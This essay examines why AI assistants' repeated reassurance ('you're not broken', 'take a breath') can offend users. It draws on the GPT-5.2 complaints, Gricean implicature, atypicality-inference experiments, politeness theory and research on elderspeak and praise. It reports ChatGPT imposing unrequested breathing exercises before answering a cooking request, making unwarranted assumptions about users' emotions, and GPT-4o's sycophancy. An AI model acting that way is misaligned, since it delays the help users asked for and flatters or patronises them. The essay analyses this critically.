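# Why repeated reassurance from an AI assistant can become insulting

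## What went wrong when ChatGPT kept telling users they were not broken?

Reassurance is meant to reduce worry or self-doubt, as in "don't worry" or "you're not overreacting". Doctors, parents and friends give it all the time, mostly without trouble. People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about illness, work and love as well as computer code, and the replies often include reassurance too. A phrase that a user might welcome once can start to irritate, and then offend, when the assistant keeps repeating it. Overuse is a plausible explanation, but nobody has established it, and it fits the best-known case poorly.

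OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and the Instant version was for some months the most-used model in ChatGPT. MacRumors (2025) reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* that it would have a warmer, more conversational tone. But according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, many users complained on Reddit that GPT-5.2 Instant told them to "take a breath" or "stop spiraling" when they had only asked for information. One said that telling people to calm down has never calmed anybody. Users felt "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions.

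OpenAI adjusted the model's tone on 10 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "not a huge change", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. On 3 March OpenAI released a successor. In the announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it conceded that the older model could seem "cringe", either overbearing or prone to "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". OpenAI thus described the fault as misreading the user. It said the new model would use phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." less often, but did not say that repetition had caused the offence.

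### Two answers to one question

OpenAI illustrated the change by publishing both models' answers to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant opened with "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." It then discussed the city's surplus of men, long working hours, transient population and dating apps. It listed habits that might be holding the user back, added that none of them made the user "unlovable", and asked for an age range and some dating history.

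The user who asked that question had not mentioned being broken. The model introduced the idea by denying it, and a denial can suggest the thing it denies. The comfort was not absurd, though, because somebody who asks that question may well wonder whether they are at fault.

GPT-5.3 Instant opened by saying that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco, including smart and attractive ones, and that "it's not usually because there's something wrong with them". This is nearly the same reassurance, but it is about people in general instead of the user. Users who feel at fault can apply it to themselves, while others can read it as a fact about the city.

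OpenAI praised the new answer for going straight to the point without the "unnecessary" and "unhelpful" opening, but that is true only of the first line. Further down, GPT-5.3 included a heading that read "You might not be the problem", a remark that dating there is harder for "high-quality people", and a closing verdict of "Not a personal failure". By a simple count, the new answer contains about as much reassurance as the old one. The personal comfort moved from the first line to the eighth numbered point and became milder, from "not broken" to "might not be the problem". OpenAI published no test of whether users prefer the new answer, but if they do, less reassurance can hardly be the reason.

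The two answers are also hard to compare fairly. GPT-5.3 referred to how the user talks about relationships and to their upcoming move to New York. Neither detail appears in the printed question, so the model had information about the user that OpenAI left out. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether GPT-5.2 had it too. A model with some knowledge of a person's history has better grounds for telling them that they may not be the problem.

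### Three kinds of frequency

A turn is one uninterrupted contribution by one party to a conversation, so the question about San Francisco is one turn and the assistant's whole answer is another. In the example OpenAI picked to show what had annoyed people, "You're not broken" opens the assistant's first turn, so it repeats no earlier reassurance in that conversation. Either something other than repetition offended people, or the repetition happened outside that conversation. This is hard to see from the word "frequency", which can refer to any of three quantities.

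ChatGPT sometimes repeated its reassurance within a single conversation. A user described a bad case in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *5.2 regressed behavior, bad memory, hallucinates*. The user had told ChatGPT that they were frustrated, needed to cook, and wanted a recommendation. ChatGPT replied that they were "not behind" and suggested breathing together and a grounding exercise, a technique for steadying someone in distress. It then explained how to make dinner, but later offered to discuss dinner after the breathing exercises. The user wrote that they were "NOT PANICKING."

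Frequency across one user's conversations is how often that person sees the phrase from one chat to the next, over days or months. The clearest account is another forum post, *Overcorrection in v5.2 is abusive*. Its writer had told ChatGPT about medical staff who used a diagnosis of mental illness to avoid dealing with a physical problem. From then on, the writer reported, ChatGPT said "you're not crazy" in every second similar situation. The writer took the phrase as an attempt at support but still found it "very insulting", because overdoing the denial implies the opposite. When the writer asked it to stop, ChatGPT made matters worse by promising never to speak of the writer's mental state again. The writer liked talking about feelings and only wanted ChatGPT to stop using that one phrase.

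Frequency across all users is the number of times the assistant gives the phrase to anybody. No individual can observe this total, but people share screenshots and jokes. Hall, in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'*, called the responses "formulaic" and noted that they had become a source of memes. Someone who has seen the memes can recognise "you're not broken" the first time it appears in their own chat, so even the San Francisco answer, which was a first turn, would repeat a phrase they already knew.

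### How one phrase reaches millions of people

Training helps explain how a single phrase becomes so common in an assistant's answers. A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any document, but it does not reliably behave as an assistant, so developers train it to imitate example answers that people have written or selected. If many of those examples open with a kind word, the model learns to open its answers that way too.

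The next stage of training uses rewards. The model produces answers, and human raters or another model judge them. Developers turn those judgements into scores, called a reward signal, and over many rounds of training the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Even if raters only slightly prefer warm openings to cold ones, the model can come to use warm openings routinely.

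When the company releases the finished model as the new default, it reaches most weekly users the next time they open ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a 'step backwards' by disappointed early users* puts that weekly total at 800 million when GPT-5.2 appeared, whereas a counsellor with a pet phrase uses it on a few dozen clients. The model also carries no record from one user's chat to another's, and often little between chats with the same person. A person who has used a phrase three times that morning may notice and stop, but the model has no record of earlier uses unless they are in the text it is given.

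ChatGPT had annoyed people with its kindness before GPT-5.2. In 2025 users objected to GPT-4o, whose tone had become so positive after a series of updates that Fortune described it as verging on sycophantic. That complaint was about praise and the later one was about comfort, but in both cases the model spoke the same way to many users. The full headline of TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn't just hyping you up* continues with "it talks that way to everyone".

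OpenAI had a safety reason to train for calm and supportive language. In an earlier post on sensitive conversations, it estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency, which would be about 560,000 out of 800 million people.

### What the complaints are worth

OpenAI did not disclose how often GPT-5.2 told users that they were not broken, or by how much GPT-5.3 reduced this, and no one else has published a rate. The GPT-5.3 announcement illustrates the change in tone with only a pair of sample answers, but it gives figures for factual accuracy. On one internal test, the model invented 26.8% fewer facts when it used the web and 19.7% fewer when it relied on its own knowledge.

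The remaining evidence consists of forum posts, some press reports that draw on them, and OpenAI's admission. The admission is the strongest of these because OpenAI can see how people use its product and had little reason to invent a fault in it. But OpenAI was also promoting a replacement, which gave it a motive to make the old model look bad.

Forum posts show that an experience occurs and what it is like, but they are a poor guide to how many people share it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyses 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on that Reddit forum over three years, and calls its members a "highly-imperfect proxy" for ChatGPT's users. Reddit's population skews young, male, white and educated. People also tend to post when something is new or stirs strong feeling, so a reassurance that quietly helped someone probably goes unreported. The data end on 30 November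 2025, eleven days before GPT-5.2 came out.

General discontent also makes the complaints harder to interpret. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts about AI assistants up to December 2025. They used a language model to classify the posts about a single system by sentiment, and found that 38% were negative and 20% positive. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, so people were already complaining more when GPT-5.2 was released. In the thread about the unwanted breathing exercises, contributors also objected to invented facts and lost memory, and several missed GPT-4o. Some of the anger at "breathe with me" may have come from those other failures.

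Counts of what assistants write would be better evidence than counts of complaints, but the categories need to separate reassurance from praise. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes a coding scheme for real conversations in which one category, positive affirmation from the assistant, combines praise, encouragement, emotional validation and reassurance. "Great idea" and "you're not broken" would both count as positive affirmation, so the category's total could not show how often users met either.

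Some users like this kind of language. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined posts by ChatGPT users and found that some had concluded that feedback which validates any position is meaningless, while others defended such feedback. One defender, who worked in mental wellness, valued GPT-4o because it didn't just tell people they were wonderful but told them that seeking support had taken courage, which is praise for something they had done.

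Complaints continued after OpenAI toned the phrase down. Nicolas (2026), in *ChatGPT*, reported for the German site ifun that GPT-5.5 Instant began to replace GPT-5.3 Instant in May 2026. *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, a later forum post, blamed a change of tone on 28 May for replies that had become "repetitive, and robotic" and full of "patronizing, forced phrases" such as "I understand why you think that way". This was much the same grievance about new wording. All of these complaints concern ChatGPT, so they do not show whether Claude or Gemini users have less to complain about.

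### The claim and its rivals

The claim to be tested is that repetition itself turns reassurance into insult. If this is true, a listener who hears the same reassurance five times should find the fifth more offensive than the first because it is the fifth, even if the reassurance suits their situation and comes at a sensible moment each time.

A rival explanation is that people take offence when an assistant soothes a worry they do not have, as with the user who wanted to cook. If so, a single misplaced "breathe with me" would be enough to offend, and repeating a reassurance would do no harm as long as it addressed a real worry. OpenAI's phrase about unwarranted assumptions lends some support to this explanation.

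Reassurance can also go wrong because it comes too early. The listener may have the worry but want the answer first, or may not yet have said anything that would justify the comfort. If timing is the problem, moving the reassurance from the first line to the eighth point was a real improvement, even though the amount barely changed.

The last rival explanation is that the reassurance is obviously a template, meaning a fixed phrase or sequence of moves used with little regard to what the listener said. Someone who recognises a template may conclude that the assistant's sympathy has nothing to do with them. This can happen the first time they are reassured, if they know the phrase from a meme, and it might not happen even the fifth time if the wording changes each time to match what they said.

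These explanations are hard to separate because frequency contributes to the others. Suppose a user has ten conversations with an assistant and doubts themselves in two of them. An assistant that reassures in all ten will do so needlessly eight times, while one that reassures only in those two never will. The user will say, correctly, that the first assistant reassures too often, but poor fit could account for all of the annoyance. Templates raise a similar difficulty because most people recognize a template only when it is repeated. Frequency might then matter only as a sign that the assistant isn't paying attention.

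The "you're not crazy" post is the best evidence for the strict claim that repetition itself can make reassurance insulting. The phrase was an at least reasonable response to a problem the writer had raised, and the writer explicitly blamed the repetition. But doctors had wrongly treated this person as mentally ill, so the word "crazy" may have been painful even if used only once. The writer doesn't say how they reacted to the phrase the first time.

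## How can a reassurance imply the thing it denies?

The forum writer who objected to "you're not crazy" thought that the phrase implied its opposite. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how a remark can do this, and one of his examples is a denial. Someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The last part literally means only that the friend has stayed out of prison so far, but the listener will wonder why anyone would mention it. Perhaps the friend is the sort of man who would steal if he had the chance, or perhaps his colleagues are crooks.

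Grice called this kind of unstated message an implicature. The listener works it out by assuming that the remark had a point.

### What listeners expect of speakers

Grice observed that conversation is usually a joint effort. Each party expects the other to contribute what the conversation requires at that stage, an expectation he called the cooperative principle. He broke it down into more specific rules, which he called maxims, under four headings. The maxims of Quantity are to say as much as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. The maxims of Quality are to avoid saying what one believes is false or lacks good evidence for. The only maxim of Relation is to be relevant. The maxims of Manner are to be clear, brief and orderly.

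Grice argues that practical help follows similar rules. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed an oven cloth, though they may be glad of it later. Help can be irrelevant because it comes too early, and so can comfort that comes before the answer.

Grice doubted whether he needed his rule against saying more than the purpose requires. He wrote that it might be argued that saying too much merely wastes time and breaks no rule of cooperation. But he suggested that surplus information can also raise side issues and mislead listeners who think it must have some particular point. He also suspected that the maxim of relevance already covered this, making a separate rule unnecessary. If surplus talk only wastes time, an unneeded "you're not broken" takes the user a second to read, but it does more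 harm if the user looks for a reason the assistant said it.

### Working out "you're not broken"

Grice required that a listener be able to reach an implicature by argument, even if in practice they grasp it at once. Take a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco and has never thought of themselves as broken. Their argument would run as follows:

1. The assistant has told me that I'm not broken.
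2. I took that for granted, and I wrote nothing to call it into question, so the statement gives me no new information.
3. I have no reason to think that the assistant makes remarks without a point.
4. This remark would have a point if the matter were in doubt.
5. The assistant can expect me to see this and has done nothing to stop me, so it must think that the matter was in doubt.

The user cannot tell from this who had the doubt. The assistant may have suspected that the user was broken, guessed that the user feared this, or supposed that most people who ask the question do. Grice's bank example is just as ambiguous, since the listener cannot tell whether to distrust the friend or his colleagues. Even on the kindest reading, the assistant has attributed to the user a worry that they never expressed.

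Grice wrote his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and he admitted that this was too narrow because people also talk to influence one another. Reassurance is meant to comfort, so "you're not broken" might have a point simply because it is kind. Step 4 still applies in that case, because people usually offer comfort to someone they believe needs it. A user who takes the remark as a kindness can still conclude that the assistant thought they were upset, much as a child who hears "don't worry" before an injection may conclude that there is something to worry about. The inference fails only when the phrase has become an empty courtesy, like "no worries" in reply to thanks.

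Another of Grice's examples concerns a speaker who gives too many assurances. A wants to know whether something is true, and B replies that it is, adds that it is certain, and lists the evidence. A may doubt that B is as sure as B claims if the excess seems unintentional, or infer that the matter is controversial if it seems deliberate. GPT-5.2's answer about dating similarly piled up assurances. A user could take this as a sign of weak conviction or of an open question, and neither is comforting.

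### When the inference disappears

Step 2 of the argument depends on common ground, which is what each person in a conversation assumes the others already know and accept. Suppose the user had written "I feel broken". The doubt would then be part of the common ground, and "you're not broken" would contradict something the user had just said. This context would cancel the inference because the remark would already be relevant and informative, so the user would have no need to look for a hidden point.

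Many real messages fall between these cases. When people ask why they can't find love, reassurance answers an unspoken worry for some and raises one for others, even though both groups send the assistant the same sentence.

A speaker can also cancel an implicature by saying they don't intend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* discusses a remark that would suggest some doubt about whether the speaker sees something red. The speaker can remove that suggestion by adding that they do not mean to imply any "reason to doubt or deny" it. This works less well for reassurance, because an assistant that added "I don't mean to suggest you thought you were broken" would withdraw the implication but bring up the subject again. ChatGPT's clumsy promise to the forum writer had the same drawback.

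If Grice is right, rewording the reassurance doesn't help much either. He expected most implicatures to survive a change of words, because they depend more on what the speaker says than on how they say it. "There's nothing wrong with you" should therefore imply much the same thing as "you're not broken".

### Why a denial makes the hint stronger

"You're doing fine" and "you're not broken" both reassure, but only the denial names the bad possibility. It also suggests that somebody believed it.

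The psychologist Peter Wason found that people judged positive sentences faster when they were true, but negative sentences faster when they were false. He suggested that people mostly use negatives to correct a mistake, as in "Mr Heath is not dead", so a negative sentence brings to mind a false belief. In a follow-up that Susan Carey ran in 1963, people completed sentences about numbered circles. They completed "Circle No. 7 is not red" faster when all the other circles were red, since someone might then easily have expected the seventh to be red too.

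Everyday speech fits this pattern. "I didn't drive to work" is a natural remark from someone who usually drives and a strange one from someone who has never owned a car. When nothing has prompted a denial, the listener has to work out who could have believed the thing denied. In a private chat with an assistant, the obvious candidates are the assistant and the user. Wason measured how quickly people responded, not whether they took offence, so his results explain why a denial suggests that someone held the belief but cannot show that anybody minds.

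Leading questions have a related effect. Someone who overhears the question "How do you keep your temper under control?" may assume the person being asked has a bad temper. According to Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, observers use their knowledge of conversational rules to infer that the questioner had evidence for raising the matter, and then treat the question itself as evidence. Answering politely can make things worse, because the answer seems to accept what the question assumed. Similarly, a user who goes along with an assistant's suggestion of a breathing exercise could look like someone who needed to calm down.

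But someone who hears another person being asked a leading question knows little about that person, whereas users know far more about themselves than the assistant does. When an assistant tells a user that they aren't broken, the user has little reason to conclude that they are. They are more likely to change their view of what the assistant thinks of them.

Research on newspaper headlines also suggests that a denial can raise a possibility without convincing people of it. In *Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks!*, participants rated the plausibility of 24 statements, first with no source and then as coming from a named newspaper. Eight of the statements were about conspiracy theories. The study discusses its results in terms of a "boomerang effect", in which readers' opinions move away from what a headline asserts. Yet participants found the official versions of events more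 plausible than the conspiracy theories.

### An experiment about paying the cashier

Grice worked from his own examples and did not test whether people search for the point of a needless remark. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested this with 24 short stories about everyday activities. In one, John, who often goes to the grocery store near his apartment, comes home with groceries and tells his roommate Susan about the trip. Susan then tells another roommate, Peter, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!"

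People assume that shoppers pay, so Susan has told Peter nothing new. Readers then rated how often John usually pays the cashier when he goes shopping, using a slider from "Never" to "Always" that was scored from 0 to 100. Other readers saw the story without Susan's remark, and their ratings served as the baseline. If the remark makes readers think that paying is unusual for John, their ratings should be lower than the baseline. Kravtchenko and Demberg call this conclusion an atypicality inference. The listener decides that something people normally take for granted must be unusual here, because someone bothered to say it.

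The experiment had three versions, run at the same time, each with 700 people in the United States. The versions differed only in how the speaker introduced the remark. Each person read six of the stories, plus unrelated filler. The average ratings across all 24 stories were as follows.

| Form of the remark | Rating without it | Rating with it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 | 13.4 |
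| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 | 10.9 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 | 5.3 |

All three drops were statistically reliable. The exclamation mark and "oh yeah" had about the same effect, while a plain full stop had less than half that effect. Kravtchenko and Demberg interpret both markers as signs that the speaker meant to draw attention to the remark. "Oh yeah" expresses no particular surprise, so surprise cannot fully explain the effect. Without such a sign, readers may not look for a point, or may decide that the speaker is a little odd or was about to say something else.

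The researchers also tested whether context cancels the inference. In another version of the story, John is usually broke and often doesn't pay. Readers of that version rated how often he pays at 48.0 without the remark "He paid the cashier!" and 45.7 with it, a negligible change. They already knew that John might not pay, so the remark was informative and they didn't need to explain why it was made. Reassuring a user who has just written "I feel broken" is a similar case. Remarks about ordinary but optional events did not lower ratings either. Estimates of how often John buys apples went from 40.8 without the remark "He got some apples!" to 42.5 with it.

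The more certain readers also were beforehand that somebody like John would do something, the more the remark tended to lower their ratings. By the same logic, "you're not crazy" should sound strangest to the users who are most sure they are sane.

GPT-5.2's answer about dating opened with its reassurance, which made the reassurance look deliberate and important. That emphasis may help explain why GPT-5.3's answer could come across better. Nobody has tested whether position in a chatbot's answer adds emphasis the way an exclamation mark does, but that would be easy to test.

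Kravtchenko and Demberg call their results inferences rather than implicatures. An implicature requires that the speaker intended to convey the message, and the readers in their study, as outsiders, could not know what Susan intended. The term "inference" also suits AI assistants, because a user can draw an inference without settling whether a language model means anything by its words.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about whether reassurance can insult a user. Its readers judged a fictional stranger's habits, mostly from what another character reported. Each reader saw the remark once, so the results don't show the effect of repeating it. The remark was about whether somebody pays at the till, which few people's pride depends on, and nobody asked the readers whether it was offensive.

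### Why a remark can comfort or unsettle

Kravtchenko and Demberg also give a mathematical account in *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning*. They use the rational speech act framework, in which a listener infers what situation would make it sensible for the speaker to say what they said. In their model, the listener simultaneously estimates what happened on this trip and what John usually does.

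For example, suppose Peter believes that, out of every 1,000 shopping trips, people who always pay make 900 and people who pay only half the time make 100. Susan mentions one in 100 payments by reliable payers but one in five by unreliable payers, so she mentions 9 of the 900 payments by reliable payers and 10 of the 50 by unreliable ones. When Peter hears her mention that John paid, the chance that John is an unreliable payer rises from 10% to about 53%.

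Now suppose that Susan mentions one payment in 100, regardless of who made it. On average, she will mention 9 payments by reliable payers and half a payment by an unreliable one. Her remark then lowers the chance that John is unreliable to about 5%, because Peter can learn from it only that John paid.

A user who is told "you're not broken" may take it at face value, as a judgement from a well-informed source, and feel better. Or they may wonder why the assistant chose to say it. The more selective they believe the assistant to be, the more they can infer from that choice. If they knew the assistant said the same thing to everybody, they could infer nothing about themselves from the reassurance.

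The basic version of the model cannot explain why an exclamation mark matters, since the punctuation does not change what the sentence states. Kravtchenko and Demberg solved this by allowing that the listener may not notice or remember a dull remark. A speaker who makes the effort to emphasise it must want it to get through, and so is more likely to have a special reason for saying it.

### A larger study with a different result

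A larger study complicates the finding about plain remarks. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, built a collection of everyday events called EventTyp and tested 450 of its items on 575 people. In one item, two friends are talking about a third, Anahita, and one says that Anahita thanked her boss. Some participants read only this, while others also read "She meant it." or "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" All then judged how likely Anahita generally is to mean it when she thanks her boss.

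With "hey, guess what", people tended to conclude that Anahita usually doesn't mean it, as in the earlier experiments. The plain remark made people more confident that she usually does, whereas Kravtchenko and Demberg had found a small drop in that condition. Chi and colleagues suggest that the earlier stories may have steered readers, since they had long introductions that mentioned the characters' habits, while the new dialogues were only a line or two long. The invented numbers about Susan show why either result is possible, because a plain mention is both evidence that the event happens and a weak sign that it needed mentioning.

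Together, the two studies support the fairly narrow prediction that emphatic reassurance about something the listener took for granted should suggest that it was in doubt. A passing reassurance might suggest this slightly, or might simply reassure.

Chi and colleagues also found that, in the emphatic condition, people drew more atypicality inferences from items where the inference was unflattering, which the researchers labelled "snarky". For example, if Anahita doesn't mean her thanks, she is insincere, so a listener can hear "guess what, she meant it!" as a dig at her. Reassurance may be unusually easy to take the wrong way because it nearly always denies something unflattering, such as being broken, crazy or overreacting. But a dig at an absent friend is a familiar kind of gossip, and a user who assumes that the assistant means well has less reason to suspect one from it.

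### Why some people notice and others do not

An average drop of 13 points could mean that every reader became slightly less sure about John, or that some changed their minds completely while others noticed nothing. To find out which, Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, asked people to explain their ratings. Low ratings mostly reflected the expected inference, but people who gave high ratings occasionally seemed to have drawn it and then rejected it.

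In one of the stories, Mary, a journalist, is seen leaving a Chinese restaurant, and a friend says, "She ate there!" One participant explained that people normally eat at restaurants but that Mary could have gone just for a drink. Another considered that possibility but dismissed it because Mary would be tired after her interviews and would probably want a meal. Similarly, a user who reads "you're not broken" might notice the hint that they could be broken but dismiss it because they have a better explanation for the remark, such as the assistant's habit of being nice.

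In *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, Liu and Demberg (2026) analysed 1,056 of these responses, from 193 people. People drew the inference in 50% of the responses, did not draw it in 43.3%, and noticed but rejected it in 6.7%. The rate of accepted inferences ranged from about 15% for one story to 71% for another, but people differed more than stories did. Those who did better on an abstract reasoning test, which involved completing patterns of shapes, drew the inference more often.

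Liu and Demberg tried to explain this with a computer simulation of a reader. The simulated reader starts with the literal meaning, finds that it makes the remark pointless, and searches for an alternative in which the remark makes sense. For example, it might infer that Mary usually only has a drink. If the search ends before it finds an alternative, it draws no inference. The researchers used a real person's score on the reasoning test to set how long each simulated reader would search. They also used estimates of how obvious each event was and how plausible the alternatives were.

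The simulation correctly predicted whether a person noticed the inference in 57.3% of cases, compared with 51.8% for a version that treated all people and stories alike. This is a weak result, because people noticed the inference in 56.7% of responses, including those in which they went on to reject it, so always predicting "yes" would have done almost as well. The link between reasoning scores and the inference is better supported than the idea that patience explains that link.

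If reassurance works the same way, two users with the same history could get an identical sentence from an assistant and both read the words correctly, yet only one of them would find an implication in it. This may partly explain why users disagree about whether such phrases are kind or insulting, though personal history probably matters a good deal too.

### Can an assistant tell what goes without saying?

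A speaker who wants to avoid an unwelcome hint has to predict what the listener takes for granted. Chi and colleagues tested whether language models can make such predictions about everyday events. In a separate experiment, they asked 330 people how likely various events are in general, such as somebody meaning it when they thank their boss. They then asked models about the same events in 28 configurations, which covered five model families, two sizes of each, and different ways of getting an answer.

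Most of the models agreed poorly with people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, only GPT-5.4, when it reasoned before answering, scored above 0.4 both for events that should be typical (0.43) and for events that should be unusual (0.51). The models also tended to give inconsistent answers. When the researchers asked about the same event again in a dialogue about a named person, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning gave the same answer more than 80% of the time for both kinds of event.

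Only six of the 28 model configurations reliably drew both of the inferences that people drew. These six took an emphatic remark about a typical event as a sign that the event was unusual for the person, and one about an unusual event as a sign that it was more common for them than expected. Four of the six were larger models that reasoned step by step first. Models that agreed better with people about which events are typical also drew more of these inferences, which suggests that the failures came partly from a lack of everyday knowledge.

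An assistant with this weakness could easily misjudge how often people who ask about dating believe that they are broken. If its estimate is too high, it will deny something that many of them never thought, and it will underestimate how unusual the denial seems to them. If its estimate is too low, it will leave out comfort that some of them wanted. It might also treat two users with the same worry differently depending on how they word the question.

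Chi and colleagues tested judgements about things like thanking a boss, not about a user's state of mind, and they did not examine what the models would say in a conversation. Besides knowing what people generally take for granted, an assistant would need to know whether this particular user is in doubt. GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested, did best, and the others date from 2024 and 2025, so later assistants may be better at predicting what their users already take for granted.

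## When does comfort read as a low opinion of the listener?

A reassurance can imply a doubt without insulting anybody. A doctor who says "it isn't cancer" to a patient who had never thought of cancer may frighten them, but the doctor wouldn't think less of them for having cancer. "You're not crazy" is riskier because people who think somebody is crazy doubt that person's account of events, make decisions for them and blame their complaints on their condition. The forum writer who objected to the phrase had experienced this with medical staff.

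An implied doubt becomes an insult when it lowers the listener's standing by suggesting they are fragile, childish or unable to cope. People seen this way tend to be treated more gently and given less say. ChatGPT did some of both with the user who wanted to cook. It was kind about their frustration but offered to discuss dinner after the breathing exercises.

### How comfort can threaten face

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the favourable image of themselves that people claim when they deal with others. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on this idea. They distinguished positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, from negative face, the wish to act freely and without imposition. Criticism threatens the listener's positive face, and an order threatens their negative face. In their theory, people use politeness to soften such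 threats.

Brown and Levinson treat sympathy as one way to look after someone's positive face, which is their wish to be approved of. "You're not broken" seems to do this by expressing approval, but it also threatens that face by suggesting that the speaker has considered whether the listener is broken. "Take a breath" also threatens negative face, the wish not to be imposed on, because it tells an adult what to do when they only wanted an answer.

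The theory includes a simple formula for how serious a threat is:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition their culture considers the act. The larger the total W, the more care the speaker should take. Brown and Levinson gave no units, so the formula can only help rank cases. For example, a manager who tells a nervous trainee to calm down risks less than a trainee who says it to the manager.

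If a stranger comforts listeners without seeming to care about giving offence, they may also infer from the wording that the stranger claims a higher standing than theirs. A more careful speaker can hint, leaving the listener free to ignore the comfort. GPT-5.3's remark that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco is a hint of this kind. Other scholars dispute whether the theory fits every culture.

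### Talking to older people as if they were children

Nurses and carers often speak to older people slowly, loudly and with exaggerated intonation. They may call a patient "my dear", or say "we" when they mean "you", as in "Have we taken our tablets yet?" Researchers call this style elderspeak. It is a form of over-accommodation, adapting one's speech to a listener more than the listener needs. *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) reports that it appears in almost a quarter of the utterances that older people hear in care settings, and that grey hair or wrinkles can be enough to trigger it. Carers usually intend it as warmth, and Brown and Levinson list pet names and a shared "we" among the devices for protecting positive face.

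Elderspeak is a way of talking to older people that resembles baby talk, and most patients do not seem to find it comforting. Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, showed 45 patients in a German hospital, whose average age was 82, two videos of the same everyday scene between a nurse and a patient. The nurse used elderspeak in one and neutral language in the other. Forty patients preferred the neutral version, four had no preference and one preferred elderspeak. The patients also rated the statement "I feel treated disrespectfully" from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.2 for neutral language and 4.0 for elderspeak.

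Thirty-four patients said that elderspeak would make them feel infantilised or put down. One said they would have felt "as if I were no longer quite right in the head", and recalled that a nurse had used the name "my princess" the week before. Although elderspeak is intended to be warm, eleven patients described it as cold or inappropriate, and nine preferred the neutral version partly because it was warm or friendly.

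A single short video produced these reactions, so a speaker can offend listeners this way without repeating anything. But the patients may have recognised a way of speaking they had already heard many times on the ward. It is also unclear from the experiment which feature offended them, because the video combined pet names, "we" and exaggerated intonation.

García argues that the combination of speech features matters more than any single one. Shorter sentences can help older people follow instructions, and they come across as practical help in a neutral voice, but with exaggerated intonation they suggest that the speaker thinks the listener is incompetent. García's article is a review with proposals for future research, so this explanation still needs testing.

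A typed answer has no intonation, but an assistant can combine other cues, such as short soothing sentences, an unrequested breathing exercise and praise for coping. If García is right, one "you're not broken" might not offend in an otherwise businesslike answer, but would irritate when surrounded by those cues.

### Praise, pity and unrequested help

Praise can also reveal a low opinion. The psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and his colleagues asked people to consider two pupils who had done equally well on an easy task. The teacher praised one and responded neutrally to the other. Adults tended to conclude that the teacher thought the praised pupil was less able. When both pupils failed and the teacher blamed only one, adults tended to think the teacher had a higher opinion of the blamed pupil.

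Praise for succeeding at an easy task can suggest low ability because people commonly believe that effort can make up for a lack of ability. If two pupils succeed and the teacher praises only one, that pupil probably tried harder, since teachers often praise effort. Somebody who has to try hard at an easy task is probably not very good at it. Blame suggests higher ability, because a teacher is more likely to be annoyed with a pupil who could have done better.

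Children have to learn to reason like this. In a 1987 study, George Barker and Sandra Graham showed children videos of a teacher responding to pupils. The youngest children thought the praised pupil was cleverer, while eleven- and twelve-year-olds, like Meyer's adults, thought that pupil was less able. In later experiments by Graham and Barker, children watched a teacher help a pupil who had not asked for help, and judged that pupil to be less able than a classmate who worked alone.

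Sympathy after a failure can lead people to doubt their ability. In Graham's 1984 experiment, children failed at a puzzle and the experimenter responded with sympathy, anger or neither. Children who received sympathy were more likely to blame a lack of ability, while those who received anger were more likely to blame a lack of effort. People generally feel sorry for someone who could not have done any better, so sympathy can suggest that the failure was unavoidable. An assistant's sympathy could have the same effect even when the user has had a real setback, as the children had.

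These findings do not show that praise is generally harmful. The review *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation* (2002) concludes that praise can strengthen motivation, weaken it or leave it unchanged. Praise helps most when children believe it is sincere and when it credits something they control. The ChatGPT user who liked being told that seeking support had taken courage received this kind of praise. Praising someone for asking a good question about a spreadsheet formula sets a much lower standard.

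Meyer's effect may also depend on comparison. People could see that the teacher treated two pupils differently for the same work. Someone chatting privately with an assistant sees only the replies they get and has to guess what another user would have received.

### Support that the recipient does not notice

If comfort can reveal a low opinion of the listener, it might work better when the listener does not recognise it as comfort. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) asked couples to keep daily diaries while one partner prepared for an important exam. Partners often reported giving support that the examinee did not report receiving. On days with this "invisible" support, examinees were less anxious and depressed. The researchers suggested that knowing one has been helped can itself be distressing.

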